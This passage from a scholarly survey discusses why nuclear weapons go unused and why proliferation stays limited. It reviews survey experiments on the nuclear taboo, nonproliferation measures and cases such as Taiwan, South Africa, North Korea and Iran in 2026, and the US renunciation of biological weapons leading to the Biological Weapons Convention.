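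### Counting soldiers and civilians

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran story that varied how many American soldiers would die if the ground war went on. When the story gave no number, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When 40,000 American deaths were expected, 50% did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

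Even when continuing the war would kill only 100 American soldiers, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike. That meant accepting 1,000 civilian deaths for each soldier saved in the smaller strike, and 20,000 in the larger one. Under a strict taboo, support would stay near zero however many soldiers were at risk. But about 70% of all choices in the study were to continue the ground war. Support for a nuclear strike was also lower than in 2017, when a majority backed the smaller strike with half as many American lives at stake. Slovic and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from an online panel, so the difference in samples may explain some of that gap.

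Later in the survey, everyone chose again from the same three options: the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 and the strike that would kill 2 million. Among people who had started with the smaller strike, 32.2% now chose one of the two nuclear options. Among those who had started with the larger strike, 40.0% did, up from 27.6%. The gap of nearly 8 percentage points apparently came from the order in which people saw the options. Several explained that 100,000 deaths now seemed low by comparison.

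This matters for real decisions because advisers choose which options a president sees and in what order. Slovic and colleagues warn that advisers could manipulate a leader in this way without intending to. A nuclear weapon does not become more useful when a worse one is listed beside it, so the decision rule cannot explain this effect. The effect is evidence that neither a stable taboo nor a careful weighing of consequences fully describes how these respondents decided.

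### How the aversion compares across weapons

Most experiments compare nuclear weapons only with ordinary bombs, so they cannot show whether people find nuclear weapons worse than chemical or biological weapons. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, compared six types of weapon. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the United States might destroy an enemy weapons factory. Each person judged ten pairs of possible strikes. The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the country attacked, the chance of success and the number of deaths, which they described only as "some", "many" or "a massive amount". This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature averaged over the others.

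| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Cyber attack instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 (small enough to be chance) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
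| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval about five times as much as the better chance of success raised it. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a moderate chance, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike. This aversion is much stronger than Press and colleagues found. Allison and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the wider choice of weapons and the fact that the enemy in their story could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

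They describe casualties as the strongest influence on approval. Respondents agreed, with 71.4% calling the number of deaths very important and 57.6% calling the type of weapon very influential. But in the table, switching to a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon lowered approval more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". People may care more about the type of weapon than they realise.

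Some of the aversion to nuclear weapons is probably an expectation of more deaths, whatever the description says. With "some" deaths, the nuclear label lowered approval by 1.11 points. With "a massive amount", it lowered approval by only

1.11 − 0.41 = 0.70 points.

Respondents apparently doubted that a nuclear weapon would kill only a few people. The remaining 0.70 is a better estimate of the effect of the weapon itself, though it may still partly reflect worries about radiation and escalation.

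The researchers argue that fear of retaliation played only a small part, because respondents thought a counterattack about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1%) and a chemical one (87.6%). But they asked only how likely a counterattack was, not how severe it would be. Someone who expects a conventional reply to a conventional strike and a nuclear reply to a nuclear one has a strong reason to prefer the conventional strike, even if both replies are equally likely.

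Studies also disagree about whether people dislike chemical or nuclear weapons more. An earlier experiment by Smetana and others found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more, possibly because they associated gas with outlaw governments. The two studies both found that people strongly dislike both weapons. This suggests that stigma does not simply follow destructive power, since a gas attack usually destroys far less than a nuclear one.

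### Would officials listen?

Citizens do not order nuclear strikes, so their views matter only if leaders share or respond to them. Smetana and colleagues tested whether public opinion sways decision-makers in an experiment on 103 members of the British parliament and 826 American and British government employees who worked on policy. Participants played a national security adviser. In the scenario, Iran had attacked their country's troops with nerve gas, after a public warning that this would bring a nuclear response. A limited nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, while a conventional strike had only a moderate chance. Some participants read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others read that 81% opposed it.

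| Group | Likely to advise a nuclear strike when the public opposed it | When the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British members of parliament | 19% | 35% |

Public opinion moved all three groups by 16 to 23 percentage points. The result for members of parliament fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each half of the sample had about 50 people, so a 16-point difference is only about eight people.

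Polls had much less influence in another scenario, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Their effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Once an enemy has used nuclear weapons, officials may think that the norm no longer applies, or that military needs leave less room for politics.

The experiment supports Tannenwald and Paul's shared claim that public disapproval can restrain the people who advise leaders. But it fits poorly with a strict taboo, because a third of the American government employees would probably have advised a nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons even against strong public opposition. The scenario made a strike unusually easy to recommend, however, because the president had already staked his credibility on a nuclear threat and Iran had broken the ban on gas first. The government employees also came from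 an online survey panel, and few are likely to have handled a nuclear crisis.

### What a survey cannot show

These experiments are good at measuring trade-offs. In them, many people accept a nuclear strike if it saves enough soldiers or works much better than the non-nuclear alternative, but they want some advantage before they choose it. The experiments cannot show what a president would do with real cities at stake.

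Scholars who believe in the taboo reply that their claim was always mainly about leaders. Reid Pauly found that officials in Cold War war games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons and worried about both retaliation and looking like warmongers. Mark Bell, another political scientist, argues that the historical evidence still shows norms playing a role in several episodes where one might have expected nuclear use. Other surveys have found that officials and members of parliament are more averse to nuclear strikes than the public is.

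A deeper limitation of the experiments is that in every story the government is already considering a nuclear strike. If a taboo works by keeping that option from reaching the president, the experiments remove its main effect from the start. Low support for a strike would therefore be strong evidence for a taboo, but high support is weaker evidence against one.

This defence cannot rescue every version of the theory. Eisenhower, Westmoreland and Nixon raised the option themselves, without a researcher to prompt them.

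### Smaller bombs and the rival explanations

Researchers usually divide explanations for non-use into a logic of consequences, in which leaders weigh gains and losses, and a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what is right. Goddard and Larkin argue that this division hides important differences within each category. Leaders who weigh consequences may fear the damage from retaliation or think retaliation very likely. Among those who follow norms, some may reject nuclear weapons as such, while others may object only because the weapons kill so many civilians.

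Accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons make it easier to tell these motives apart. The B61-12, a new American bomb, can be set to a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. The warhead on a Minuteman III missile has a yield of 300 kilotons and typically lands 120 to 200 metres away. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. They add that any nuclear weapon would still cause mass death in a city, and that fire and radiation are hard to predict.

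If leaders abstain because nuclear weapons are nuclear, a smaller bomb changes nothing. If they abstain to spare civilians, it removes much of their objection. The effect on retaliation could go either way. Suppose an attacker expects a 1% chance of an answer that would do 5,000 units of damage, so that

*R* = 0.01 × 5,000 = 50.

If both sides switch to smaller weapons and the damage falls to 500, *R* stays at 50 only if the chance of retaliation rises tenfold, to 10%. Nuclear use becomes less dangerous for the attacker if the chance rises by less than that, and more dangerous if it rises further because a limited reply is much easier to order.

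Norms can also change as people argue about them. Goddard and Larkin give the example of armed drones, which helped governments defend targeted killing as a way to spare civilians, despite an existing norm against assassination. Supporters of small nuclear weapons could make the same argument. Dill and Sagan (2025), in *Creeds and Contestation*, find that American nuclear planning changed after the United States accepted that the laws of war apply to it. But American officials have interpreted those laws in ways that keep some doubtful targets on the list. A rule against killing civilians needlessly can thus restrain how a government plans a nuclear strike and also make the strike seem legitimate.

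### How much non-use does the taboo explain?

The ideal test of the nuclear taboo would be a war in which a nuclear-armed state was losing, had a good target for a nuclear weapon, and faced an enemy without nuclear-armed backers. No war since 1945 clearly meets all three conditions. The enemy in Korea and Vietnam had nuclear-armed backers, and the coalition in the Gulf was winning easily. There is a stronger case that a norm restrained the United States when it decided not to use gas in the Pacific.

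A norm against nuclear use nevertheless affected decisions. Officials expected nuclear weapons to harm them more politically than conventional weapons that did the same damage. Presidents complained about this political harm, planned around it and stopped work that might expose them to it. *S* was therefore positive from at least 1950, and the norm may also have reduced *V*.

Paul's tradition of non-use fits the records better than a taboo does. Except perhaps in Powell's case, the records do not show that a taboo stopped leaders from weighing the advantages and disadvantages of using nuclear weapons. Between nuclear powers, fear of retaliation is enough to explain non-use, and in most other wars the weapons' low usefulness explains much of it. Stigma probably mattered most when a nuclear weapon offered some advantage but not a decisive one. If so, the tradition is least reliable when a government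 faces defeat and believes a few small nuclear weapons could prevent it.

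## Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Four states had nuclear weapons when he spoke. Nine have them now, though many more could build them. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) cited an estimate that about 30 countries had the industry and expertise to make them quickly if they chose to.

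Many governments without nuclear weapons once considered getting them. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts 17 dedicated weapons projects. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay counts 31 to 38 programmes, including those that states only considered. If all 17 projects are among them, the two counts together give a rough picture of how the programmes ended.

| Outcome | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Built weapons and still has them | 9 |
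| Built weapons and dismantled them (South Africa) | 1 |
| Started a dedicated project that failed | 6 |
| Outcome still open (Iran, which denies wanting a bomb) | 1 |
| Considered or explored weapons without a dedicated project | 14 to 21 |
| Total | 31 to 38 |

Most of the governments that gave up therefore did so before they had a dedicated project that could fail. One was Sweden, which researched a bomb for about two decades.

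### How the spread is limited

Under the decision rule, a government builds a bomb when

*q* × *V* > *K* + *R* + *L* + *S*

where *q* is the chance that the programme succeeds and *K* is what it costs. *R* now includes the expected damage from an attack on the programme, and *L* includes sanctions. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons change one or more of these terms.

The first obstacle is making the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, which takes large, specialised plants. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that the cost and difficulty of producing this material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons before and after the treaty came into force. Supply controls focus on the material because the basic science has been public for decades.

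Export controls make the plants harder to build. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on what its members may sell and on what conditions. These controls lower *q* and raise *K*, but they do not stop every sale. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

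Members of the NPT without nuclear weapons must also declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the amounts and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. For a long time they looked mainly at declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War they found large secret facilities in Iraq. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. Inspections raise the chance that other governments will discover a weapons programme in time to respond, though inspectors cannot stop one themselves. The IAEA's board can report violations to the UN Security Council.

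One response is to impose sanctions. In 1976 and 1977 the US Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in the most sensitive nuclear equipment, with some exceptions. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian reactors can strengthen the threat of sanctions, because they attract monitoring and give a country more to lose.

Security guarantees lower *V* instead. If an ally promises nuclear retaliation on a country's behalf, the country gains less from having its own bomb. The United States planned to hand some of its weapons in Europe to NATO allies in wartime, partly to keep them from building their own. But an ally that kept its promise would risk retaliation against itself, so a government may doubt the promise. Sagan notes that this doubt is one explanation of why Britain and France built their own weapons.

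Governments have also used force, with mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, apparently setting the programme back badly. Its attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 seems to have had the opposite effect. Hymans argues that Saddam Hussein had only vague intentions until then, and that the attack led him to start a dedicated weapons project.

An invented example shows how these measures combine. Suppose a bomb is worth 20 units to a government, its programme costs 4 and has a 90% chance of success, and it expects a 20% chance of sanctions that would cost it 15. It compares

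0.9 × 20 = 18 with 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 7,

and builds. If export controls cut the chance of success to 60% and raise the cost to 6, it compares 12 with 9 and still builds. If inspection instead raises the chance of sanctions to 60%, it compares 18 with 13, and again it builds. With both measures in place it compares 12 with 15 and gives up. Neither would have been enough alone.

### Does joining the treaty change what states do?

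Members of the NPT try to build nuclear weapons less often than non-members. But states that don't want nuclear weapons have the least reason to stay out of the treaty, so we would see this difference even if the treaty had no effect.

Suppose that 80 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and 20 want them. All 80 join the treaty, and so do 10 of the 20. Among the states that want nuclear weapons, half of the members and half of the non-members try to build them. That is five of the 90 members (about 6%) and five of the 10 non-members (50%). The treaty appears to cut the risk by almost nine-tenths, even though it has had no effect.

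*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why real data do not easily solve this problem. Some members of the treaty never wanted the bomb. Others did, but joined because of pressure from allies or the offer of civilian technology, and then found that inspections made a weapons programme too risky. In other cases, a new leader may regret a predecessor's decision to join but fear that leaving would reveal his plans. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds of government, but all three will claim that they never wanted nuclear weapons.

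Statistical studies disagree on whether membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is associated with less proliferation. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 earlier studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few states have ever built the bomb, and governments keep the dates of their programmes secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result.

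Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to allow for self-selection in their 2016 study. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its other characteristics, and then matched similar cases in which one country had joined and the other had not. CSIS reports that they estimated a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

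Matching can only correct for differences that researchers can measure. In the invented example, it would remove the treaty's false effect if researchers knew which 20 states wanted the bomb, but leaders who want the bomb try to hide their intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, but a smaller one could still have exaggerated the effect. I think the treaty probably reduces the pursuit of nuclear weapons, though by less than their nearly sixfold difference suggests.

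CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives another argument for the treaty, that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that intends to build the bomb can refuse to join, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, or leave legally with three months' notice. Still, either choice is a warning to other governments. Kaplow (2015) found that a state's pattern of nuclear treaty membership significantly affects how likely others are to act against it, at some sacrifice to themselves, if it seeks the bomb. If so, part of the treaty's effect comes from the information it gives to governments that are willing to enforce it.

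### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

Self-selection makes the NPT look more effective than it is, but it may hide some of the effect of sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, accepts that sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way, but argues that their main effect is to deter governments from starting one. Governments that depend on the United States for trade or protection never start because they expect sanctions to hurt them badly. The only governments that go ahead and face sanctions are therefore isolated ones with little to lose.

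The visible record of sanctions could be misleading because it omits the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. Suppose 20 governments consider a nuclear programme. The threat deters 15, the other five go ahead, and sanctions then stop one of them. Imposed sanctions would have failed in four of five cases, even though the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

Miller's MIT thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), tests the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new list of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It reports that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policy began in the late 1970s. The timing helps separate the effect of sanctions from that of security guarantees, because if American protection alone explained these states' restraint,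 they should have abstained just as often before the policy changed.

According to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Miller attributes most of this decline to the threat of sanctions. The timing fits his explanation, but export controls were tightening and more states were joining the NPT in the same years, so the timing alone cannot show that the threat of sanctions was the main cause. Scholars who reviewed his later book for ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, largely found the argument convincing.

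A threat of sanctions also has to include a believable promise to lift them. Miller (2019) recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful once a government accepts a deal. If a government expects to suffer whether or not it stops pursuing nuclear weapons, the threat gives it no reason to stop.

### Programmes that failed through bad management

Hymans doubts that outside efforts are the main reason so few states have nuclear weapons. All seven dedicated nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those took about 17 years. Nuclear knowledge had spread in the meantime, so the later projects should have been faster.

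He blames the way governments ran their weapons projects. Such a project needs thousands of skilled people to cooperate, admit mistakes and solve unforeseen problems. The early projects gave scientists a good deal of professional independence, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later ones belonged to governments with weak civil services, whose leaders relied on threats and rewards and interfered in technical decisions.

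His main example is Iraq, where in 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first working machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed rotor cracked in its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had made no weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought everything Khan had to sell, and when inspectors arrived in 2003, they found much of it still in packing crates.

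These cases show that money and equipment are not enough, but they are weaker evidence that export controls and sanctions mattered little. Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing Hymans's book, notes that Kamel turned to black-market suppliers to make up for lost time, which exposed the centrifuge programme to foreign scrutiny. He could have avoided that risk if he had been able to buy openly. Mistakes also set a badly run programme back further when it cannot easily replace broken equipment.

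The record before 1970 is perfect only if Sweden's long effort doesn't count as a dedicated project. Hymans also says the NPT became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, about 20 years after the slowdown began. That timing is a good reason to doubt that inspections caused the early slowdown, but Miller's explanation depends on American sanctions, not inspections, and the sanctions laws date from the 1970s.

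The two accounts complement each other. If the threat of sanctions deters governments with close ties to the United States, the governments that still try to build nuclear weapons will tend to be the isolated, authoritarian ones that Hymans considers bad at running big scientific projects. Sanctions would then explain why so few governments start weapons programs, and bad management would explain why so many of those programs fail.

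### Why a government wants the bomb

Inspections and sanctions matter only to a government that has some interest in nuclear weapons. Sagan describes three models of where that interest comes from. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to meet a foreign threat, especially a nuclear one, and goes without if it faces no such threat or has a reliable ally. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of politicians, scientists or military officers at home. In the norms model, building the bomb or giving it up symbolizes what kind of country a state is.

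The security model explains one chain of programmes well. The Soviet Union was responding to the American bomb, China to American threats, India to China, and Pakistan to India. But a historian can usually find a foreign threat after the fact. In India's case, the first test came ten years after China's. Supporters of the model attribute the delay to technical work, but domestic politics could also help explain it. Sagan concludes that each model explains some cases well and others poorly.

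Farago (2025) disagrees, after comparing several countries' decisions to pursue or abandon the bomb. He accepts that politics and norms influence nuclear policy but argues that security concerns shape both. He warns the United States not to rely on norms or democratic institutions to restrain allies that face growing nuclear threats.

The choice of model affects policy because the remedies can conflict. An American promise to use nuclear weapons on an ally's behalf reduces the ally's need for its own. But the promise also implies that nuclear weapons are valuable, which undercuts the norm the NPT is supposed to build.

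### Taiwan, South Africa and North Korea

Taiwan began working towards a bomb in the late 1960s, after China's first test. It ratified the NPT in 1970 but continued the work in secret. In 1977 the United States, on which Taiwan depended for arms and protection, made it dismantle the most sensitive parts of the program. Taiwan later resumed the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States, and American officials soon forced Taiwan to close the reactor it could have used to make plutonium.

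Taiwan is one of the clearest cases of restraint in the nuclear record. It faced a nuclear-armed government that claimed its territory, it had capable scientists, and it tried twice to develop nuclear weapons. The case does not fit Devereaux's view that states give up only weapons they do not much want. But the United States, a far stronger country with thousands of nuclear weapons, forced Taiwan to stop.

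The United States did not press every government so hard. Bell et al. (2023) say its policy included deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals opaque. They also credit the United States with persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. In return, Ukraine received assurances about its borders. Russia broke those assurances in 2014 and again in 2022, so a government offered a similar bargain today may well ask for more.

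South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and stored them in pieces at a secret site. Its white-minority government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, including the Cuban troops in Angola. Sagan explains that the government planned to reveal the weapons in an emergency, and to test one over the ocean if necessary, to shock the United States into helping. It stopped the programme in 1989 and destroyed the weapons in 1991.

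President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the threat had disappeared. By his account, *V* had fallen, so dismantling the weapons took less restraint than it appears. His government also wanted to end the country's isolation. It was negotiating a transfer of power to the black majority, and some scholars suspect that it did not want to leave its successors a bomb. South Africa joined the NPT only in 1991, after it had decided to disarm, so the treaty's rules did not force the decision. But membership gave it a recognised way to prove that it had given up the weapons.

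North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Inspections worked in 1992, when inspectors found that the country's declaration did not match their own measurements. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in late 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls it the only member to have successfully evaded the treaty's controls.

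Other governments knew about North Korea's programme for more than ten years and could not stop it. Sanctions and force had been much more effective against Taiwan and Iraq. Sanctions on North Korea were weak because it traded little with the United States and China did not want the North Korean government to collapse. Using force was dangerous because North Korean artillery could hit the South Korean capital.

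### The treaty and Iran in 2026

The NPT now has 191 members, who meet about every five years to review it. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The 2015 conference failed over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

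The main dispute at the 2026 NPT review conference was over Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in nine days later. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted the draft say Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning the attacks on its inspected sites. The conference president decided that agreement was impossible and did not put the draft to the members.

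The American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage, denying inspectors access and stockpiling uranium enriched to levels with no civilian purpose. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked one that "obviously had no nuclear activity". The claim of no nuclear activity is hard to believe, since Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, far above what ordinary power reactors use. But Iran is not known to have built a nuclear weapon.

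Countries without nuclear weapons also complained about disarmament, on which the five recognised nuclear powers had promised in the treaty to negotiate in good faith. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes how those five worked together at the conference to remove any commitment to begin such negotiations. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972.

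Warhead numbers have fallen sharply since the 1980s. The Carnegie Endowment puts the combined American and Soviet total at nearly 38,000 in 1970 and over 62,000 in 1985, and the American and Russian total at about 26,000 in 2005. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that all nine nuclear states together had about 12,200 in January 2025. The reductions came mainly from the end of the Cold War and agreements between the two largest nuclear powers. They are little evidence of whether the NPT prevents the spread of nuclear weapons, because the number of nuclear states rose over the same period.

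The failed conferences are also poor evidence that the treaty has stopped working. Members' legal duties do not depend on a conference agreeing on a final document, and no country has left since North Korea. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the treaty's record impressive but warns that proliferation pressures are growing. It notes that the 1985 conference reached agreement even though arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty to survive and set aside their disputes.

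Iran is a more serious test. Inspectors found violations, as they had in North Korea, and sanctions did not persuade the government to give up enrichment. Two countries, one of which has never joined the NPT, then attacked Iran. Other governments could conclude that anyone who breaks the rules will be punished severely. They could also notice that North Korea, which left the treaty and built the bomb, has not been attacked in a similar way.

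In the rule for building a bomb, an attack lowers *q* by destroying equipment and killing experts, but it can raise *V* by convincing a government that only a bomb will keep it safe. If *q* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while *V* rises from 20 to 50, the expected value of a programme, *qV*, rises from 12 to 15. Iraq's response to the Osiraq raid suggests that an attack can have this effect. It is too early to say whether the same has happened in Iran, and it will be harder to find out if inspectors cannot get in.

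## Biological weapons: renounced, banned and secretly built

International inspectors caught North Korea and Iran breaking nuclear rules. The treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated it for about 14 years before a scientist from its programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work.

No single explanation for the rarity of biological weapons, whether low usefulness, technical difficulty, law or taboo, fits the whole history. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before any treaty required it. The Soviet Union signed a ban in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that cared nothing for law or taboo, tried to make these weapons in the early 1990s and failed.

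Armies have seldom used biological weapons. Japan spread disease in China during the Second World War, where its victims could not retaliate with the same weapons, and reportedly infected thousands of its own soldiers. Cross thinks Rhodesia's government in the 1970s is probably the only one to have used them since. He says South Africa used biological agents too, but apparently for assassinations.

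### Why the United States stopped

The American programme began during the Second World War, with its main laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Secret field trials showed that biological weapons could kill on a mass scale, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book about the programme. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), which draws on declassified records and later histories, describes how the army also staged mock attacks with substitute agents in the New York subway and at an airport in Washington.

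Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that Fort Detrick nevertheless had great trouble getting any of the armed forces to want the weapons it made. Commanders like to know how many aircraft a mission needs, and for most diseases nobody could tell them. The army did have good data for one disease, from conscientious objectors who volunteered to be infected and treated, but as far as Meselson knows the Air Force still didn't buy the weapon. He doubts that the forces ever formally adopted a biological weapon, but he seems to be misremembering, because they had accepted a few in the 1950s.

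The United States could already destroy cities with nuclear weapons and fight battles with explosives, which helps reconcile the trials with the lack of buyers. Even if a biological weapon could kill a great many people, it added little to either capability because it took days to work and might spread to the wrong people.

In April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected growing criticism of them. President Richard Nixon's science advisers recommended that the United States renounce biological attack and destroy its stocks. Laird and the State Department wanted to keep only research for defence and to guard against surprise, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, wanted to keep offensive research as well. On 25 November Nixon sided with the civilians. The United States would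 keep some chemical weapons for retaliation but no biological weapons, which he said had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

Meselson had been making a different argument since 1963. On a tour of Fort Detrick, he asked why the army made anthrax, and a colonel told him that it would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear arms. Meselson concluded that this was the reason to stop. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in keeping the power to destroy cities expensive.

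His argument adds a term to the decision rule. If *g* is the increase in the chance that a hostile state gets the weapon because the United States has developed it, and *H* is the harm that would follow, the programme is worth having only when

*V* > *g* × *H*.

Suppose biological weapons add 2 units to American strength, but American work on them makes a hostile programme 10 percentage points more likely, and such a programme would do 50 units of harm. The work then adds 5 units of expected harm for a gain of 2, so the United States should stop, even if it has no moral objection and fears no immediate retaliation.

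This reasoning fits neither popular explanation. It assumes that the weapon works, so it is not a case of practical failure, and it does not rest on law or stigma. It also gave the government a reason to play down what the trials had found. The Issues in Science and Technology review suggests that Nixon's renunciation was partly a misleading message to poorer countries that biological weapons had little military value and were not worth the effort.

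The message could easily have backfired. Meselson worries that warnings about biological weapons give people ideas, and says he never published an article about how terrible they were. In a 1999 memo that journalists later recovered in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his group had noticed these weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Reputation helps explain the timing of Nixon's decision. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002), the main archival study of the decision, stresses television reports in early 1969 that brought the programme to public attention. The government also faced criticism for using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Nixon wanted credit for the change, and the day after his announcement he had Henry Kissinger tell White House staff that President Johnson could not have done it.

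Biological weapons had little military value, so the United States gave up little by renouncing them, and public criticism gave Nixon a reason to do so in 1969. How much Meselson's argument influenced the decision is harder to judge. He was a friend of Kissinger and sent him papers, but the claim that the argument was unbeatable is his own, and he made it more than fifty years later. Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

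### The argument over toxins

Nixon's announcement did not cover toxins, which chemists can sometimes synthesize. The military's toxin stockpile was small, and the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, meant to incapacitate rather than kill, deserved more research. They still wanted to keep the whole category. Meselson says they disliked giving up anything because it set a precedent.

Kissinger's paper gave the president three choices: renounce all toxins, only those that came from living organisms, or none. Kissinger recommended the middle option, perhaps to avoid a fight with Laird. Meselson sent a memo with the usual military arguments, but he added a section on the president's authority and credibility. There he repeated a Washington Post editorial's question of how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism.

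In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared much about toxins anyway.

If Kissinger's account is right, this is a clear case of stigma deciding the outcome, though it had little to overcome because the government placed so little value on toxins. A government that values toxins at *V* = 1 gives them up when the political embarrassment *S* is 2, but the same embarrassment would not have stopped a government that valued them at 10.

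### A ban without inspectors

Britain had already drafted a treaty against biological weapons, and Nixon backed it. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly 190 states now belong.

The central article of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, along with equipment for delivering them in war. Other articles require members to destroy any they have, to refrain from helping anyone else acquire them, and to pass national laws enforcing the ban.

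The ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. This lets the treaty cover agents that nobody had invented in 1972, but an outsider who sees the microbe learns very little about whether the laboratory is breaking the ban. Harris explains that governments mostly control nuclear technology, whereas universities, companies and individuals all over the world use biological materials and equipment.

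The members spent several years negotiating a protocol to add inspections, until the United States rejected it in July 2001. The American government doubted that the protocol could detect cheating and feared that visits would expose its defensive research and companies' trade secrets. Harris also reports that the American biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries opposed inspections.

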